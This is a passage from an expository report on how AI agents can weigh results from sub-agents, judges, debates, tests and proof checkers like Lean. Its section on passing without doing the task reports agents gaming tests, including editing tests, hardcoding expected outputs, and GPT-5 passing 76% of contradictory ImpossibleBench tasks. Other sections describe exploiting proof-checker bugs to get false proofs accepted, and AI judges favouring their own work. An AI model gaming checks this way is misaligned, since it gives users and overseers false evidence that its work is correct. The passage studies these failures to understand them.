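| Orchestrator, plus messages between sub-agents | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

Separate agents failed on 63.0% of tasks and single agents on 53.4%, so failures were only about 1.2 times as common, not 17.2 times. Under the model above, a team can multiply the failure rate by at most its number of parts, and these teams had at most four agents. Kim and colleagues also found that the three arrangements with some form of checking made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent, although the errors measured in their traces grew by a factor of four or more. The trace measure evidently reflects something other than errors in the final answer, and it did not predict success once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams.

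The ranking of the teams is more believable than the sizes of the differences between them. Teams that checked work before combining it did better than those that didn't. How much checking helps depends on how well the parent agent spots errors, and the parent is often judging the work of a copy of itself.

### Whether models favour their own work

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own output too highly. Counting how often a model acting as a judge picks its own answer is a poor way to measure this. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) points out that a strong model may pick its own answers because they are better.

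*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing how a judge ranks its own answer to a medical question with how a panel of other models ranks the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the panel did, even though nobody told it who had written each answer. Removing the scoring rubric did not weaken the effect.

Models may favour their own text partly because they recognise it. According to *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), Panickssery and colleagues showed in 2024 that leading models could recognise their own text and favoured it, that models better at recognition had a stronger bias, and that fine-tuning could increase both. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) had model judges guess which outputs were their own. On programming problems, its measure of self-preference, where 1 means none, was 1.88 for the outputs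 that judges recognised. The measure was still 1.48 when the comparison included only the outputs each judge found most predictable, so familiarity could not fully explain the bias. But the outputs a model recognises may also be the ones that best match its ideas of good work, in which case recognition would accompany the bias without causing it.

An authorship label alone can change how an LLM judge scores a piece of work. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), judges gave their own work an average score of 5.16 when it was correctly labeled as theirs and 4.60 when it was labeled as another model's. A separate experiment removed any trace of writing style by having the judges rate selections that models had made. Without labels, the judges showed no significant self-preference after controls for selection quality and judge strictness.

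In the medical study, by contrast, revealing which model had written each answer reduced self-preference by about 8%. One possible reason is that judges already favour their own style, so a label adds little. Another is that a model may not connect the author's name with itself, though it would make the connection if told that it wrote the text. Either way, hiding authorship seems to remove only a small part of the problem, because a copy's style is still there.

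Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study by Jinming Yang and colleagues of 20 models, in which greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse. So when an agent has to choose between a human's draft and a copy's, even a strong model may reject the better one.

A lenient reviewer can still be useful, mainly when it objects. Suppose 80% of sub-agents' reports are right, and a copy reviewing them approves 95% of the right ones but also 60% of the wrong ones. Its approval raises the chance that a report is right from 80% to only 86%, while its rejection lowers it to 33%. A copy with a fresh context also has one advantage over an agent rereading its own reasoning. It receives the work as someone else's message, and Tsui found that models correct far more planted errors when work is presented that way.

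### Debate compared with a plain vote

In a debate among copies, each copy answers the question, reads some or all of the others' answers and then answers again. This can go on for several rounds, and a vote usually decides the final answer. If debate helps, it should do better than a vote on the copies' first answers.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, made that comparison with five copies of a model on seven sets of questions. They used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, both small by current standards. The table gives accuracy for the version in which every copy reads every answer.

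| Method | Qwen, average | Llama, average | Qwen, arithmetic | Qwen, formal logic |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| One copy | 72.1% | 62.0% | 81.4% | 49.1% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% | 99.0% | 54.0% |
| Two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% | 76.0% | 55.6% |
| Three rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% | 67.0% | 50.0% |
| Five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% | 67.0% | 47.6% |

On arithmetic, a vote among the first answers from five copies of Qwen was almost always right, but after two rounds of debate the group did worse than one copy working alone. Copies must have given up correct answers after reading wrong ones. Other versions of debate, in which copies read only some of the answers or a central copy combined them, did not beat the vote on average either.

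The results behind these averages vary by test set. Qwen's whole shortfall after two rounds comes from arithmetic and school mathematics. On the other five sets, debate beat the vote four times, by one to three percentage points, and tied with it once. Llama's debates did worse than the vote on five of the seven sets. So debate sometimes helps a little, but it can make results much worse where the copies' first answers were already good.

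### Why talking often adds nothing

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a model in which each copy keeps a tally for every possible answer. Suppose a copy's tally is 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 60%. It then reads five answers, each with a 60% chance of being right, and adds them to the tally. If four are right, its belief rises to 70%. If two are right, it falls to 50%. On average, three are right and its belief stays at 60%. Choi and colleagues prove that beliefs in this model are a martingale, meaning that in every round the expected next value equals the present one.

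A vote gains less once the copies have read one another's answers, because they then tend to go right or wrong together.

But copies in the model only count answers, and the best argument for debate is that a copy can read another's reasons and see that they are sound. A copy that has divided total growth by ten might well correct its answer when another points out that growth compounds. Choi and colleagues also improved on ordinary debate by giving correct answers more influence, but in practice a scaffold can do this only if it has some sign of which answers are correct.

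Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a model that allows for persuasion by good reasons. In each round, a wrong copy becomes right with probability a, and a right copy becomes wrong with probability b. Accuracy then moves towards

a / (a + b)

whether it starts above or below that level. Suppose a round corrects 20% of wrong copies and misleads 10% of right ones. Discussion then favours the truth two to one, but the level is only 67%. A group that starts at 50% improves to 55% after one round, while a group that starts at 80% falls to 76%, because it has many more right copies to mislead. This fits Qwen's results on formal logic and arithmetic. It fits the commonsense questions less well, where Qwen started at about the same accuracy as in arithmetic and debate helped, so the two probabilities must vary with the subject.

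*PACE* also proves that copies with the same evidence can't add information by talking. They may still reason better, since a debate gives them more computation, but a single agent could use that computation for further attempts. If the copies have different evidence, talking can add a lot of information. For example, suppose three copies each see a different coin toss and must say whether the total number of heads is odd. Any one or two of the tosses give no information about the answer, but all three determine it.

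Models don't always take advantage of this. In a controlled experiment, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi split the evidence for four-option questions among the agents, and they failed to combine it. Debate did better than a group that used less compute and didn't communicate, but worse than a placebo in which the content of the messages did not match, and worse than random guessing.

### Comparisons at equal cost

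A debate should also be compared with something that costs as much. If K agents debate for T rounds, counting their first answers as a round, and read only the previous round's messages, the tokens they use would pay for

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

separate attempts, where r is the share of an attempt's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. When r is one half, five copies that answer and then revise once cost as much as 20 separate attempts. Comparing them with one attempt, or even five, flatters the debate.

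Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine studies of multi-agent systems. The systems beat a single attempt in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these they did not beat a baseline that used several attempts. On average, the systems scored 4.2 percentage points lower than baselines that used repeated sampling or an equal budget. The studies cover different systems and tasks, so a particular team could still work well.

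*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compares single agents with multi-agent teams on questions that require combining several facts, giving both the same number of thinking tokens. Single agents matched or beat the teams throughout. The data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory, partly explains this. It implies that a report based on evidence can't contain more information about the answer than the evidence itself. A short report can still be more useful than the evidence if the parent agent would otherwise miss the relevant parts of a hundred pages of meeting minutes.

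### What goes wrong in multi-agent systems

Cemri and colleagues (2025) classified the failures of multi-agent systems in a taxonomy called MAST. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), their data covers more than 1,600 annotated traces from seven widely used frameworks, and the taxonomy has 14 kinds of failure in three groups. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports each group's share of the failures recorded in an analysis of more than 200 traces: 41.77% for problems in specifying the task or the system, 36.94% for misalignment between agents and 21.30% for verification. These shares don't show how often the systems failed.

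The label "misalignment between agents" covers more than bad communication. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the taxonomy to its own agents and puts 32.3% of failures in that group. In almost two-thirds of those, agents acted against their own stated reasoning (13.2% of all failures) or drifted from the task (7.4%), which a single agent can also do. Agents ignored another agent's input in 1.9% of failures and withheld information in 0.8%. Problems with checking were more common. Checks were missing or incomplete in 8.2% of failures and approved wrong work in 9.1%.

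Counts like these can't show what caused a failure, particularly if researchers look only at failed runs. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) deliberately limits itself to failed runs to study how errors spread through discussion. But if agents ignore each other just as often in successful runs, ignoring each other may do little harm.

Adding agents can also replace one kind of failure with another. In a study of customer-service tasks, *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), teams ran out of steps or failed to act more often than single agents did, but failed in other ways less often.

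### When delegation is worth it

The results depend much more on the task than on the number of agents. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, an orchestrator with sub-agents solved 80.8% more financial analysis tasks than a single agent, because sub-agents could study news, company filings and operations separately. On a planning game where each step depends on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. Across all tasks and arrangements, the average effect of using a team was −0.3%.

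Coordination used up many of the team's reasoning tokens. A single agent took 7.2 turns per task and an orchestrated team took 27.7, so with the same total number of tokens, the team had about a quarter as many per turn. Teams also tended to help less once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. Current models are considerably better than the ones in this study, which suggests they gain less from teamwork on the same tasks, though they may gain more on harder ones.

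Parallel search is the clearest benefit. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) describes agents that publish short findings to a shared store instead of waiting for one another. Performance kept improving up to 128 agents. It hardly dropped when one agent failed at every step, because that agent published nothing. An agent that published false findings would be more dangerous, since the others would build on them.

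Delegation makes sense for the user's list of two hundred towns, because each sub-agent can research one town in a fresh context, and an error about Marrowby doesn't affect the next town. Splitting up the work on Marrowby alone makes less sense, because the sub-agent computing the growth rate needs to know what the one checking the boundaries found. If the agent delegates the boundary check, it should ask for an answer of perhaps fifty words that lists the records the sub-agent searched, the years they cover and anything it couldn't open.

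## Tests, proof checkers and other external verifiers

An external verifier applies the same procedure to a piece of work however the agent produced it. Its result can deserve more weight than the agent's own reasoning, partly because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Few people can factor 8,051 in their heads, but it is easy to check that 83 times 97 equals 8,051. Similarly, working out a tenth root by hand is laborious, but checking that ten increases of 2.01% take Marrowby's population from 50,000 to about 61,000 requires only repeated multiplication.

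A verifier also fails in different ways from the agent. If the agent and all its copies divide ten years' total growth by ten, they will agree on 2.2% a year. The user's test compounds that rate, gets about 62,200 people instead of 61,000, and rejects the answer.

The most important property of a verifier is how rarely it passes wrong work. The lenient reviewer described earlier approved 95% of correct reports and 60% of wrong ones, so its approval had a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. If a simple test passes 99% of correct answers and 2% of wrong ones, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 49.5, even though the test involves no understanding of the task.

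### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language in which people and models write mathematical statements and proofs as code. It treats a statement as a type, much as "whole number" is a type in other languages, and a proof as an object of that type. Checking a proof therefore means checking that the object's type is the statement it is meant to prove.

An author usually writes a Lean proof using commands that, for example, simplify an expression or argue by induction. Lean expands these commands into a proof object that contains every step. A small program called the kernel checks each step against fixed logical rules. A faulty command or a model that guesses may produce a bad proof object, but the kernel should reject it. Lean is well suited to language models because nobody has to trust the proof's author.

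Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. A reader who trusts Lean's kernel needs to read only the final statement and the definitions it uses.

A proof checked in Lean also settled the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns polynomials whose inputs are bits and whose values stay between 0 and 1. A bit's influence measures how much flipping it changes the value on average. The conjecture is that if such a polynomial varies appreciably, at least one bit has substantial influence, however many bits there are. An ordinary computer can then predict a quantum computer's yes-or-no answer on most random inputs by reading one influential bit after another, so the quantum computer can't do the same task with exponentially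 fewer reads.

In 2019, two mathematicians announced a 19-page proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture that turned out to be wrong. Before studying the paper carefully, Scott Aaronson, who co-proposed the conjecture, wrote in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)* that it looked "very approachable and clear".

PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the company's research system, which ran a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of a run, and that Lean accepted it. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson says he doesn't yet understand the proof but believes it because Lean checked it and human experts have read and understood it. The experts can also tell whether the formal statement is the conjecture that people cared about, which Lean can't do.

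Lean can also help authors who doubt their own work. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) contrasts Tom Hales, who wanted to convince the world that his proof of the Kepler conjecture was correct, with Peter Scholze, who wanted to convince himself about one of his results. An agent unsure of its reasoning has the same need as Scholze.

### What an accepted proof leaves open

The kernel is a program and can have bugs. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two that could make it accept a proof of any statement, even a false one (Lean, 2026). Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. It mattered only when a malicious program ran in the same process as the kernel. According to Lean (2026), such programs already had more direct ways to cheat. The second bug could also get a false proof past comparator, the tool Lean recommends for checking proofs that may be dishonest.

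Ramana Kumar used the second bug to "refute" the Collatz conjecture, an open problem in mathematics. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* reports that Nanoda, an independent checker, also accepted the false proof. Nanoda did not have Lean's bug, but the proof also exploited an unrelated bug in a slightly older version of Nanoda.

Two separately written checkers will rarely make the same mistake about a proof written in good faith. But someone who wants a false proof accepted can look for one that both checkers accept, and then their agreement is little evidence that the proof is correct. An agent that keeps trying until a checker accepts may find such a proof without intending to deceive anyone.

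Bugs like these have little effect on confidence in ordinary proofs. According to *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, the developers pushed a fix within an hour of the report. The fault was in the program, not in Lean's logic. An author could trigger it only by sending a declaration directly to the kernel, because Lean's front end catches the error. An agent relying on a stranger's proof should check it with current versions of both programs.

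Flaws outside the kernel can also mislead users. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean marking a nonsensical proof as checked because of a flaw in a function that extracts part of a string. *Lean4Lean* describes a checker for Lean written in Lean, with proofs that parts of the kernel are correct. That work exposed another soundness bug, although no such project can completely certify Lean from within Lean.

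An accepted proof also depends on its axioms, the statements it assumes without proof. Ordinary Lean mathematics uses three standard ones, but an author can add others, including the claim being proved. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, so an agent can easily check whether any were added.

Checking that a formal statement means what its author intended is harder than checking its proof. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, so a formula copied from a textbook may change meaning. A theorem can also be true only because nothing meets its conditions. For example, Lean would accept a proof that every even prime greater than 2 is divisible by 7, because there are no such primes.

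The risk grows with the number of definitions a statement needs. Stating Fermat's Last Theorem requires only whole numbers, addition and powers, while stating the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture requires polynomials, variance and influence. A theorem about a real program needs a description of the machine that runs it.

### Proofs about 123 software libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a joint project with the company Theorem that produced proofs about 123 open-source libraries. The project started from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any makes it crash. For each library, a small program called a harness passes the input to the library through a particular series of calls.

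The project compiled each harness together with its library and produced a formal statement that the harness would not crash. Claude then wrote a proof in Rocq, another proof assistant, and Rocq's kernel checked it. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total at about 180 million lines.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that each of the 239 programs exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Fuzzing could not establish this, because there are about 10^240 possible inputs of 100 bytes alone. The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs, including some that appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes.

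The guarantee holds for single-threaded programs with a fixed amount of memory, running on mathematical models of a RISC-V processor and of Linux. It does not cover hardware faults or libraries that a program loads while running. Where Claude had to patch a bug first, the proof applies to the patched version, so the guarantee does not cover older copies of the library that an agent might use.

*Pre-QED*, a critique from November 2026, shows that the proofs have a more basic limit. Each proof covers only one way of using a library, so a different but equally legal order of calls might still crash it. *Pre-QED* provides harnesses that model all legal uses of 29 libraries and invites others to prove that the libraries never fail under them.

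A program can also do the wrong thing without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes logic bugs, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. These bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. If a library reads Marrowby's count from the wrong column of a table, a proof that the library never crashes won't reveal the error.

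In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) recommends naming the properties that someone has proved instead of calling software "formally verified". Keles favors proving facts about compiled programs because nobody then has to trust the compiler, though the models of the processor and operating system still need checking. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a memory error in Lean's runtime, the software that runs compiled Lean programs. The proofs had assumed that the runtime worked, but fuzzing a verified version of the compression library zlib exposed the error.

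### Retrying until a test passes

A test suite checks a program only on the inputs that someone chose, so a program can pass every test and still have bugs. If a sound test fails, though, the program has a bug.

The chance that a passing attempt is correct also depends on how often the agent's attempts are correct. Suppose an agent retries a hard task until an attempt passes a test. Only 1% of its attempts are correct, and the test passes 99% of correct attempts and 2% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, 99 of the 100 correct ones and 198 of the 9,900 wrong ones would pass, so only a third of the 297 passing attempts would be correct.

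The agent will need about 34 attempts on average to get a pass. If its summary then records only "test passed", a later instance may assume the work is almost certainly right. The table shows how the same test performs for agents of different ability, and what happens if the work then passes a second, equally good test with independent errors.

| Share of attempts that are correct | Chance of being right after one pass | After passing both tests |
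| -: | -: | -: |
| 1% | 33% | 96% |
| 10% | 85% | 99.6% |
| 80% | 99.5% | 99.99% |

Running the first test again would add no evidence, and a second test that misses the same errors would add little. If a test of Marrowby's growth checked only that the answer was between 0% and 5%, an answer of 2.2% would pass every time.

Retrying is much safer with a proof checker. If the checker accepted one wrong proof in a million, the odds that an accepted proof was correct would be about 10,000 to 1, even for an agent that is right only 1% of the time. An agent can therefore submit thousands of bad proofs and still trust the one the checker accepts, provided the statement being proved is the intended one and the agent is not learning to exploit the checker.

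### Passing without doing the task

The 2% in the example applies only if wrong attempts are honest mistakes. An agent that reads the test can exploit its weaknesses, for instance by returning the expected outputs from a list or by editing the test. The agent has then produced the pass itself, so the pass is not evidence that the work is correct.

In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini changed the tests for coding tasks to contradict the written instructions. An agent could pass only by violating the instructions, so every pass counted as cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one version based on real software repairs. Newer models may behave differently, but the design distinguishes high scores from useful work, which an ordinary test suite cannot do.

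Hiding the tests from the agents nearly eliminated the cheating but deprived them of useful feedback. As a compromise, a scaffold can let an agent run some tests and keep others hidden for the final check. The agent should treat a test as evidence about the user's request, not as a replacement for it, and tell the user if the two conflict.

### Right answers with weaker reasoning

Even an honest agent with a working tool can substitute the tool's results for reasoning. In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) describe this as "tool-induced myopia", in which access to a code interpreter narrows a model's reasoning to what the interpreter can compute. They collected 1,679 competition-level mathematics problems for which code is helpful but not sufficient, and tested seven models on 1,000 of them with and without an interpreter.

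GPT-5 compared the two versions of each solution and chose the one with fewer errors in logic, assumptions, strategy and calculation. These comparisons covered only problems with correct final answers.

| Model | Accuracy without code | Accuracy with code | Comparisons won by the solution with code |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0% | 28.7% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 71.9% | 44.0% |
| o4-mini | 45.1% | 64.4% | 50.9% |
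| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0% | 40.5% | 58.6% |
| Average of all seven | 37.8% | 43.3% | 47.6% |

On average, code improved the answers but slightly weakened the reasoning. Solutions with code had fewer arithmetic errors but more unjustified inferences, and they left out slightly more of the steps in the reference solutions (48.8% against 46.2%). However, the judge preferred the solutions with code for the two models that gained most in accuracy.

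The gap widened in solutions with more tool calls, which may partly reflect the kind of task that leads to many calls. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also read 70 solutions their measures had flagged as high-risk and found the problem in 54.3% of them. This figure does not measure how common the problem is in ordinary solutions.

When GPT-4.1 was told to treat code results "only as helpful hints", a judge preferred its solutions to its usual ones with code in 52.7% of comparisons, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%. Training the model on pairs of better and worse reasoning raised the preference rate to 58.2% and accuracy to 27.6%. A separate model that scores individual steps rated both versions lower than the original, so the evidence that the reasoning improved is mixed.

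One typical shortcut is to search for a minimum numerically. Suppose an agent must prove that x + 4/x is never below 4 for positive x. It could try a million values and find none that gives less than 4, but this leaves every other value unchecked. The proof takes one line:

x + 4/x − 4 = (√x − 2/√x)² ≥ 0

A square is never negative, so this covers every positive x at once.

Long runs of successful checks have misled people. In 1919, George Pólya conjectured that, for any number above 1, at least half of the whole numbers up to it have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. The first exception is 906,150,257. An agent that had tested the first 900 million cases would have had good evidence for a false statement.

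Checking cases proves a theorem when an argument shows that there are no other cases. Most of the philosophical dispute over computer proofs concerns a theorem of this kind.

### Relying on a proof that one cannot follow

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken showed that a smallest counterexample would have to contain one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. A computer then ruled out all of them in about 1,200 hours, which no person could have done by hand.

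Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a person can read through it and check that it works. In the four-color proof, mathematicians accepted a key step on the basis of a computer's output. Tymoczko concluded that they knew the theorem partly through experience, as they would know the result of an experiment.

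Thomas Tymoczko compared the use of computers in proofs to relying on Simon, an imaginary Martian genius whose colleagues come to accept results because "Simon says" so. On this view, an agent should treat the proof checker Lean's acceptance of a proof as a measurement from an excellent instrument. The agent needs evidence that Lean works, and it should lower its confidence if it learns that the version it used has a kernel bug.

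Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveyability matters to how people check a proof, but not to whether something is a proof. On his view, the computer gave mathematicians a new way to check proofs without changing what a proof is. An agent that accepts this view can call a computer-checked result proved, but should still record what checked it.

Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied that traditional proofs also depend on experience. A mathematician who does a long calculation on paper relies on what they wrote down and on having worked carefully. The point applies strongly to an AI agent, which reads its earlier steps as text. If relying on a record makes knowledge empirical, much of the agent's own reasoning is empirical too. The proof checker Lean is usually more reliable than that reasoning.

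Tyler Burge went further in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998), arguing that relying on a computer can give a priori knowledge, whose justification does not rest on experience. He held that people are entitled to accept what an apparently rational source presents as true if they understand it and have no reason for doubt. Reading the screen gives them access to the message but is not part of their justification. On this view, an agent that understands a checked theorem could accept it without understanding the proof or first studying Lean's record, though news of a bug would give it reason for doubt.

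Anna-Sara Malmgren objected in 2006 that anyone who accepts a claim on another's word also relies on having correctly perceived what the other said, and that this reliance is an empirical part of the justification. The objection matters in practice for agents because an agent never observes a proof checker's kernel at work. It reads a tool return stating that the kernel accepted a proof, and a tool that is faulty or designed to deceive could return the same text.

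In 2007, Konstantine Arkoudas and Selmer Bringsjord argued that Tymoczko's worry is much weaker once people separate finding a proof from checking it. Georges Gonthier had by then completed a proof of the four-colour theorem that Coq (now called Rocq) checked in full. Anyone relying on that proof has to trust one small checker instead of a large collection of special-purpose programs. Arkoudas and Bringsjord hold that such a proof can justify belief in much the same way as a surveyable one.

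These positions differ on what kind of knowledge a checked proof gives, but an agent can estimate how likely the theorem is to be true without settling that question. They matter more for what the agent should do when something goes wrong, such as whether to trust by default or wait for evidence.

Proofs that software has checked but few people understand are now common. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes the 372 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026. They include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about how hard some problems are to solve even approximately. Lean had checked that proof, but almost no human had yet understood any of the new proofs. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help.

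An agent can safely use a theorem that Lean has accepted as a premise if it has checked the statement, the axioms and the version of Lean. But it cannot tell from Lean's acceptance whether the proof would still work under slightly different assumptions. If the user's problem differs slightly from the theorem, the agent has to follow the proof, or write a new one and submit that to the checker.

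## Trust between copies in logic and decision theory

An agent can rely on a Lean proof it cannot follow because Lean's kernel checks every step. But a copy might report that it has proved a theorem without sending the proof. A theorem of logic shows that if both instances reason from the same axioms by the same rules, and are consistent and capable of ordinary arithmetic, the agent cannot prove that everything the copy proves is true.

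### Löb's theorem

Martin Löb published the theorem in 1955. It concerns formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms and rules of proof. A system that can express facts about whole numbers can also express facts about its own proofs, because one can encode a proof as a number. Löb showed that if such a system can prove

if P is provable, then P

then it can also prove P. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) concludes that a proof system can trust itself about a statement only "when it already knows the answer".

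For an agent and a copy with the same axioms, "the copy can prove P" and "I can prove P" amount to the same claim. Trusting the copy about P therefore means being able to prove the conditional above. The argument uses a sentence that refers to itself, which Kurt Gödel's method of encoding makes possible:

L: if L is provable, then P

The agent can now reason as follows.

1. Suppose L is provable. Then the agent can also prove that L is provable.
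2. L and the fact that L is provable together imply P. So if L is provable, P is provable too.
3. The agent trusts the copy about P, so if P is provable, P is true. Therefore, if L is provable, P is true.
4. Step 3 is the sentence L itself, so the agent has just proved L.
5. Since L is provable, P follows from step 3.

These steps work for any statement P, with or without evidence for it. Let P be "1 = 2". If the agent could prove the statement "if my copy proves that 1 = 2, then 1 = 2", these steps would give it a proof that 1 = 2. A consistent agent therefore cannot prove that statement, even though the trust it expresses seems modest, since it amounts to believing that the copy will never prove something absurd.

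### The Löbian obstacle

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the consequence for AI, which they called the Löbian obstacle. They considered agents that take an action only after proving that it meets some standard, such as safety. Suppose one of these agents could leave a decision to a copy of itself. It can prove that the copy will act only after proving that the action is safe. To conclude that the action will be safe, it must also prove that whatever the copy proves safe is safe, but Löb's theorem prevents it from proving this.

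According to *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, an agent can trust only reasoners with strictly weaker systems than its own, where trusting a reasoner means formally proving that its conclusions will be true. If each agent in a series builds the next and must be able to trust it, each successor would need a weaker system than its builder's.

The agent could avoid this problem by predicting exactly what the copy will do, but then it might as well make the decision itself. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), it instead needs to trust that a future self will apply its intelligence to the same goals, without predicting what that self will do. Researchers call this Vingean reflection, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. The encyclopedia entry *Vingean reflection* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers could not predict its moves, but they knew how it searched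 through possible games, so they had good reason to believe it would try to win.

The obstacle also affects an agent's trust in its own past. In the notebook problem, from the post *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, an agent short of memory proves a difficult theorem and writes it in a notebook. When it reads the entry a week later, it can infer that it proved the theorem, but its logic does not let it conclude that the theorem is true. Barnett's detective has a similar problem with his diary because he needs evidence that he was reliable, but the agent is stuck even if it is certain that it followed its rules perfectly.

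### Ways around the obstacle

The simplest remedy is for the copy to send its proof. The agent can check each step and end up with its own proof of P that has no premise about the copy. But this uses up the memory that the notebook was meant to save, and it can't help with proofs that a future instance hasn't written yet.

Another approach is to weaken the logic. The five steps assume that if something is provable, its provability is provable (step 1), that what follows from provable statements is provable (step 2), and that whatever the agent has proved counts as provable (step 5). *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief make matching assumptions and become inconsistent once they allow self-referential sentences, and it proposes two logics that avoid the problem. A logic that keeps both trust and self-reference must give up some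 part of these assumptions. For instance, it might describe an agent that can know something without knowing that it knows it.

Another approach is to change the conditions under which an agent may act. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Weaver (2013) added a notion of assertibility to arithmetic, so that a sound system can in effect verify its own soundness. He also suggested that an agent could act on "P is provable" as if it were P, without adding P to its theorems, which would let the agent use its notebook.

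Weaver's suggestion does not solve the related imitation problem, in which an agent facing a hard decision sees that a copy in the same situation has already chosen an action, and tries to save work by doing the same. The agent can prove that the copy's choice is based on P being provable, or provably provable, or some longer chain of this kind, but it cannot prove how long the chain is.

If imitation is too easy, an agent can take an action that nobody has checked for safety. Suppose a perfect predictor tells an agent which action it is about to take. If the agent reasons that it takes only safe actions, so this one must be safe, it will take the action and make the prediction true, whatever the action is. The imitation problem therefore stipulates that the copy decided without imitating anyone. Two sub-agents would make the same mistake if each approved a payment because the other had.

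A related danger is the procrastination paradox. *Embedded Agency* explains that agents who trust their future selves without reason tend to be consistent, but may postpone a task forever because they can always do it later. Some designs avoid both this paradox and the Löbian obstacle. In one, called model polymorphism, the agent trusts an exact copy about future decisions but not about the decision the agent faces now.

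### Trusting a later self with probabilities

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. *Trusting Yourself (Formally)* asks how much a consistent thinker could then trust its own reasoning. An agent might believe that it is perfectly calibrated, so that 70% of the claims it holds with 70% confidence are true. But if this belief extends to claims it holds with 100% confidence, it implies that everything the agent is certain of is true, so Löb's argument applies again. The post suggests that an agent might avoid this problem by never being completely certain of anything.

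In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues developed a much fuller theory called logical induction. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so it can't describe someone who is 60% sure that a particular huge number is prime. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to such claims before it can prove or refute them. It revises those probabilities so that no reasonably fast betting strategy can win unlimited money from it while risking only a limited amount.

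One result is a form of self-trust. Conditional on its later self giving a claim a probability above 70%, the inductor's present probability for the claim is at least about 70%. This resembles total trust, with the later self as the source. The inductor can accept its later self's judgement without proving that this self never errs.

The guarantee applies only in the long run, and the algorithm is far too slow for practical agents. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) also notes that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, because it has not yet done much computation.

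*Formalizing the presumption of independence* discusses a case closer to a copy's report, in which a hypothetical procedure estimates quantities from arguments that may fall short of proof. If the procedure learned that a good argument for a high estimate existed, it might raise its estimate without seeing the argument. Löb's theorem does not seem to forbid this, but studying the idea properly would require a clearer picture of how such a procedure would work.

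### Whether a track record is enough

People predict their own behaviour fairly well without proving anything about it, and critics of this research have asked why AI should be different. An agent can count how often a copy's past reports were right and apply Bayes' rule. Engineers also routinely verify particular programs without first proving that their methods are sound in general.

Defenders accept that ordinary human reasoning does not run into the obstacle. They are concerned about an AI that rewrites itself, perhaps billions of times, and must keep its goals throughout. If each of a billion changes has a one-in-a-million chance of doing serious damage, about a thousand of them will. To keep the total risk below 1%, the risk from each change must be below about one in 100 billion. No feasible track record could show that the risk is that low, and formal proof is the only method defenders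 know of that might.

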